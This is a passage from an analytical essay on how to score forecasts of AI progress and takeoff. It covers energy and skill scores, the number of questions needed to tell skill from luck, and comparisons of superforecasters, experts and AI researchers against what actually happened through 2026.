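It is also possible to score the path as a whole. The energy score extends the CRPS to several values at once. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent random draws from the forecaster's possible paths, $y$ is the real path, and the bars mean straight-line distance, the score is

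$$\text{ES} = \mathbb{E}\lVert X - y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert$$

Suppose progress in each of two years will be either fast (1) or slow (0). Ann thinks both years will be fast or both slow, with equal probability. Ben gives each year an independent 50% chance of being fast. Scored one year at a time, Ann and Ben always tie. The energy score grades both years together, and lower is again better. If both years turn out fast, Ann scores 0.35 and Ben 0.43. If only one is fast, Ann scores 0.65 and Ben still scores 0.43. Scoring the years together matters for takeoff because people who expect a feedback loop expect one fast year to make the next one faster. But a whole path scored this way still counts as only one observation.

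### Beating a simple trend

A forecaster can come close without any skill if a ruler on a chart would have come just as close. A skill score measures the improvement over a baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's average error}}{\text{baseline's average error}}$$

A forecast's skill score is 1 if it is perfect, 0 if it is no better than the baseline, and negative if it is worse. By METR's figures at the time, the time horizon grew by 1.65 doublings between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November. METR's long-run trend of one doubling every 7 months predicted 1.04 doublings, and a doubling every 4 months, in line with more recent models, predicted 1.82. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, and that his own forecasts were often about halfway between the two. A forecast of 1.43 doublings, halfway between the two predictions,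 would have scored 0.64 against the slow trend and −0.27 against the fast one. The grader therefore has to choose the baseline in advance, because someone who picked it afterward could make the same forecast look good or bad.

Scores should also cover a forecaster's reasons. Two people might both have predicted that Anthropic's progress would double in speed, one because AI would do more of the research and the other because the company would buy more computing power for experiments. Their totals would score the same, but only the first person's reason involves the feedback loop. In AI 2027's first grading, good results on computing power similarly made up for poor ones on AI's own contribution. Forecasters can make their reasons easier to check by publishing the intermediate steps they expect, which can also reveal mistaken reasoning before the forecast's deadline. Redwood Research's *What's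 up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* did this for Anthropic's forecast by making it more precise and working out what would have to happen first.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a long list of independent events each have a 60% chance of happening. One forecaster correctly says 60% every time, and another says 50%. When an event happens, the better forecaster's Brier score is 0.16 compared with 0.25, an advantage of 0.09. When it doesn't, the scores are 0.36 and 0.25, a disadvantage of 0.11. The average advantage is

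$$0.6 \times 0.09 - 0.4 \times 0.11 = 0.01$$

and its standard deviation on a single question is 0.098, almost ten times as large. After $n$ questions the expected lead is $0.01\sqrt{n}/0.098$ standard errors. It reaches 1.645, the usual threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, only after about 260 questions. Even then the better forecaster has just an even chance of passing the test, and an 80% chance requires about 590 questions. If the questions came as trajectories of 12 points with a correlation of 0.8, 260 independent questions would take more than 200 trajectories.

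Larger disagreements need much less data. If the truth is 80% and the rivals say 80% and 50%, about 20 questions are enough.

Real tournaments have the same problem. Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with AI forecasting bots. Its spring 2026 bot tournament had 297 scored questions, and the professionals' tournament covered about a third of the bots' questions (*FutureEval Spring Results*). That summer, the professionals led the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time. A year earlier, a lead of 20 points was statistically significant.

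Among many forecasters, someone will have an impressive record by luck. If 200 people answer 20 even-odds questions by tossing coins, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them gets 16 or more right. On the next 20 questions, that person should expect to get 10 right. Readers of AI forecasts mostly know the forecasters whose earlier predictions turned out well, and AI 2027 cites its authors' "previous forecasting successes" as one of its foundations. New predictions by these people are therefore a fairer test of skill than the ones that made them known.

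### Evidence that skill lasts

Some forecasters have lasting skill. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a large US geopolitical forecasting tournament, named the most accurate 2% of its participants superforecasters. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that of everything the project tried, selecting good forecasters improved its teams' accuracy the most. Selection would have had no such effect if the top scores had been pure luck. The superforecasters' exact numbers were also informative, since rounding them to the nearest 10 percentage points made their Brier scores significantly worse. Other participants' scores didn't worsen until the rounding was about three times as coarse.

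Telling skill from luck took many questions. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says the company, which grew out of the project, considers people for certification as superforecasters only after they have forecast at least 100 questions. Those questions are mostly about events within months, often in politics, so it was unclear whether the skill would carry over to AI.

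In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 had answers by 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
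| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' and multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favor of the experts. This treats the results as independent, but all four reflect how fast language models improved. If their correlation were 0.8, they would count as only 1.2 independent results, and a rough correction would lower the ratio to about 3.4. The experts probably did understand AI progress better, but the evidence for this is only about as strong as one successful forecast would provide.

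Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both expected too little from AI and too much from climate technology. For example, they thought removing carbon dioxide from the air would be much further along by 2024 than it was. Individual members of both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't clearly beat the trend. Most importantly for takeoff, accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks, so a good record on benchmarks gives little reason to trust someone's forecast of what happens after AI takes over AI research.

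### Who underestimated AI

Forecasters have overestimated AI progress on some measures and underestimated it on others. An analysis for Open Philanthropy of an earlier Metaculus tournament found that people underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) but 20 points too low for the hacking test Cybench. The forecasters expected a score of 88% on the coding benchmark where AI 2027 had also predicted too high a score, and the best result was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

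A forecast can also look accurate for a while by luck. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Their predictions seemed about right overall, but a second survey made that success look much less like skill.

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected progress to be too slow. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months typically took six to 18. AI 2027 was one of the most accurate forecasts in the comparison. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median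 AI researcher thought AI would need until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Todd also graded his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue may turn out too high. He agrees that most forecasters, including him, rightly expected little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

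His comparison is good evidence that many people relied too much on the slow pace before 2024. But he made it just after a run of spectacular results in mathematics. Most of the misses he lists also happened because the faster trend continued, so together they should count as one or two errors rather than a dozen. The comparison doesn't establish that superforecasters will always predict the slowest progress, either. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular AI panel when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

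Both groups underestimated near-term progress. They expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

All of this concerns the trend in capabilities, so the 39% cap from the worked calculation applies to these records too.

### Questions about takeoff itself

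Few of the forecasts graded so far are about what happens once AI can do most AI research. In February the AI Futures Project expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027. The 2022 tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One of them, which is about timelines rather than takeoff speed, asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favor the experts by a likelihood ratio of 9, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09.

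For vague milestones, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel asks people to predict what the panelists themselves will later say, such as whether more than half will agree that general AI exists. This guarantees an answer, but the answer is an opinion, so a forecaster could score well by understanding the panel rather than AI. Such questions are also easy to misreport. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after a reader pointed out that it had presented one of them incorrectly.

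An earlier round of the panel came closer to the subject. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of questions designed around the idea that AI's help with AI development could cause an explosion in capabilities. Forecasters could answer similar questions about METR's study, giving probabilities for its next estimate of AI-driven acceleration at each company, with the last estimate as a starting point. People who expect the acceleration to compound should give different probabilities from those who expect it to level off, and the questions would resolve before takeoff is over.

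Skill would be hard to tell from luck because there would be so few answers. If outside evaluators published four such estimates a year, and each counted as independent, it would take 65 years to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 60% from one who says 50%. If the first forecaster correctly said 80% instead, it would take five years.
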